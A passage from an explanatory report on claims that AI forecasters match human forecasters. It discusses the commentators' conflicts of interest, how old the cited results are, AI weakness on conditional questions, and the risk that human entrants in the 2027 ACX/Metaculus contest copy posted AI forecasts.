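Many people who comment on these results have a stake in them. The Straits Times article quotes founders of FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, which all sell AI forecasts. It also describes the Metaculus Cup as a contest among "prediction champions", whereas the Hindustan Times notes that the entrants weren't necessarily the world's best.

Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried FutureSearch's forecaster at the company's invitation before writing about it. He also runs a yearly contest with Metaculus. FutureSearch wrote a detailed critique of earlier parity claims, including the one for 539, and it competes with the companies and researchers who make such claims. Metaculus has interests on both sides, since it sells the services of its Pro forecasters and AI companies donate model credits to its bot tournaments.

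This helps explain which evidence people choose, though it doesn't make the claims wrong. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' statement that its Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" every time. That was true of the results then available, but the latest was a year old. Wilson (2026) published the spring result less than six weeks later in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

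Astral Codex Ten's broad claim applies only to ordinary questions about whether something will happen. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AIs significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there still thought AIs trailed the top superforecasters on such questions.

New contests may make human and AI forecasts harder to separate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, AI agents can enter the contest and win prizes, and Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. If entrants can read those forecasts before the deadline, a person who scores as well as the bots may have done so by copying the posted forecasts.
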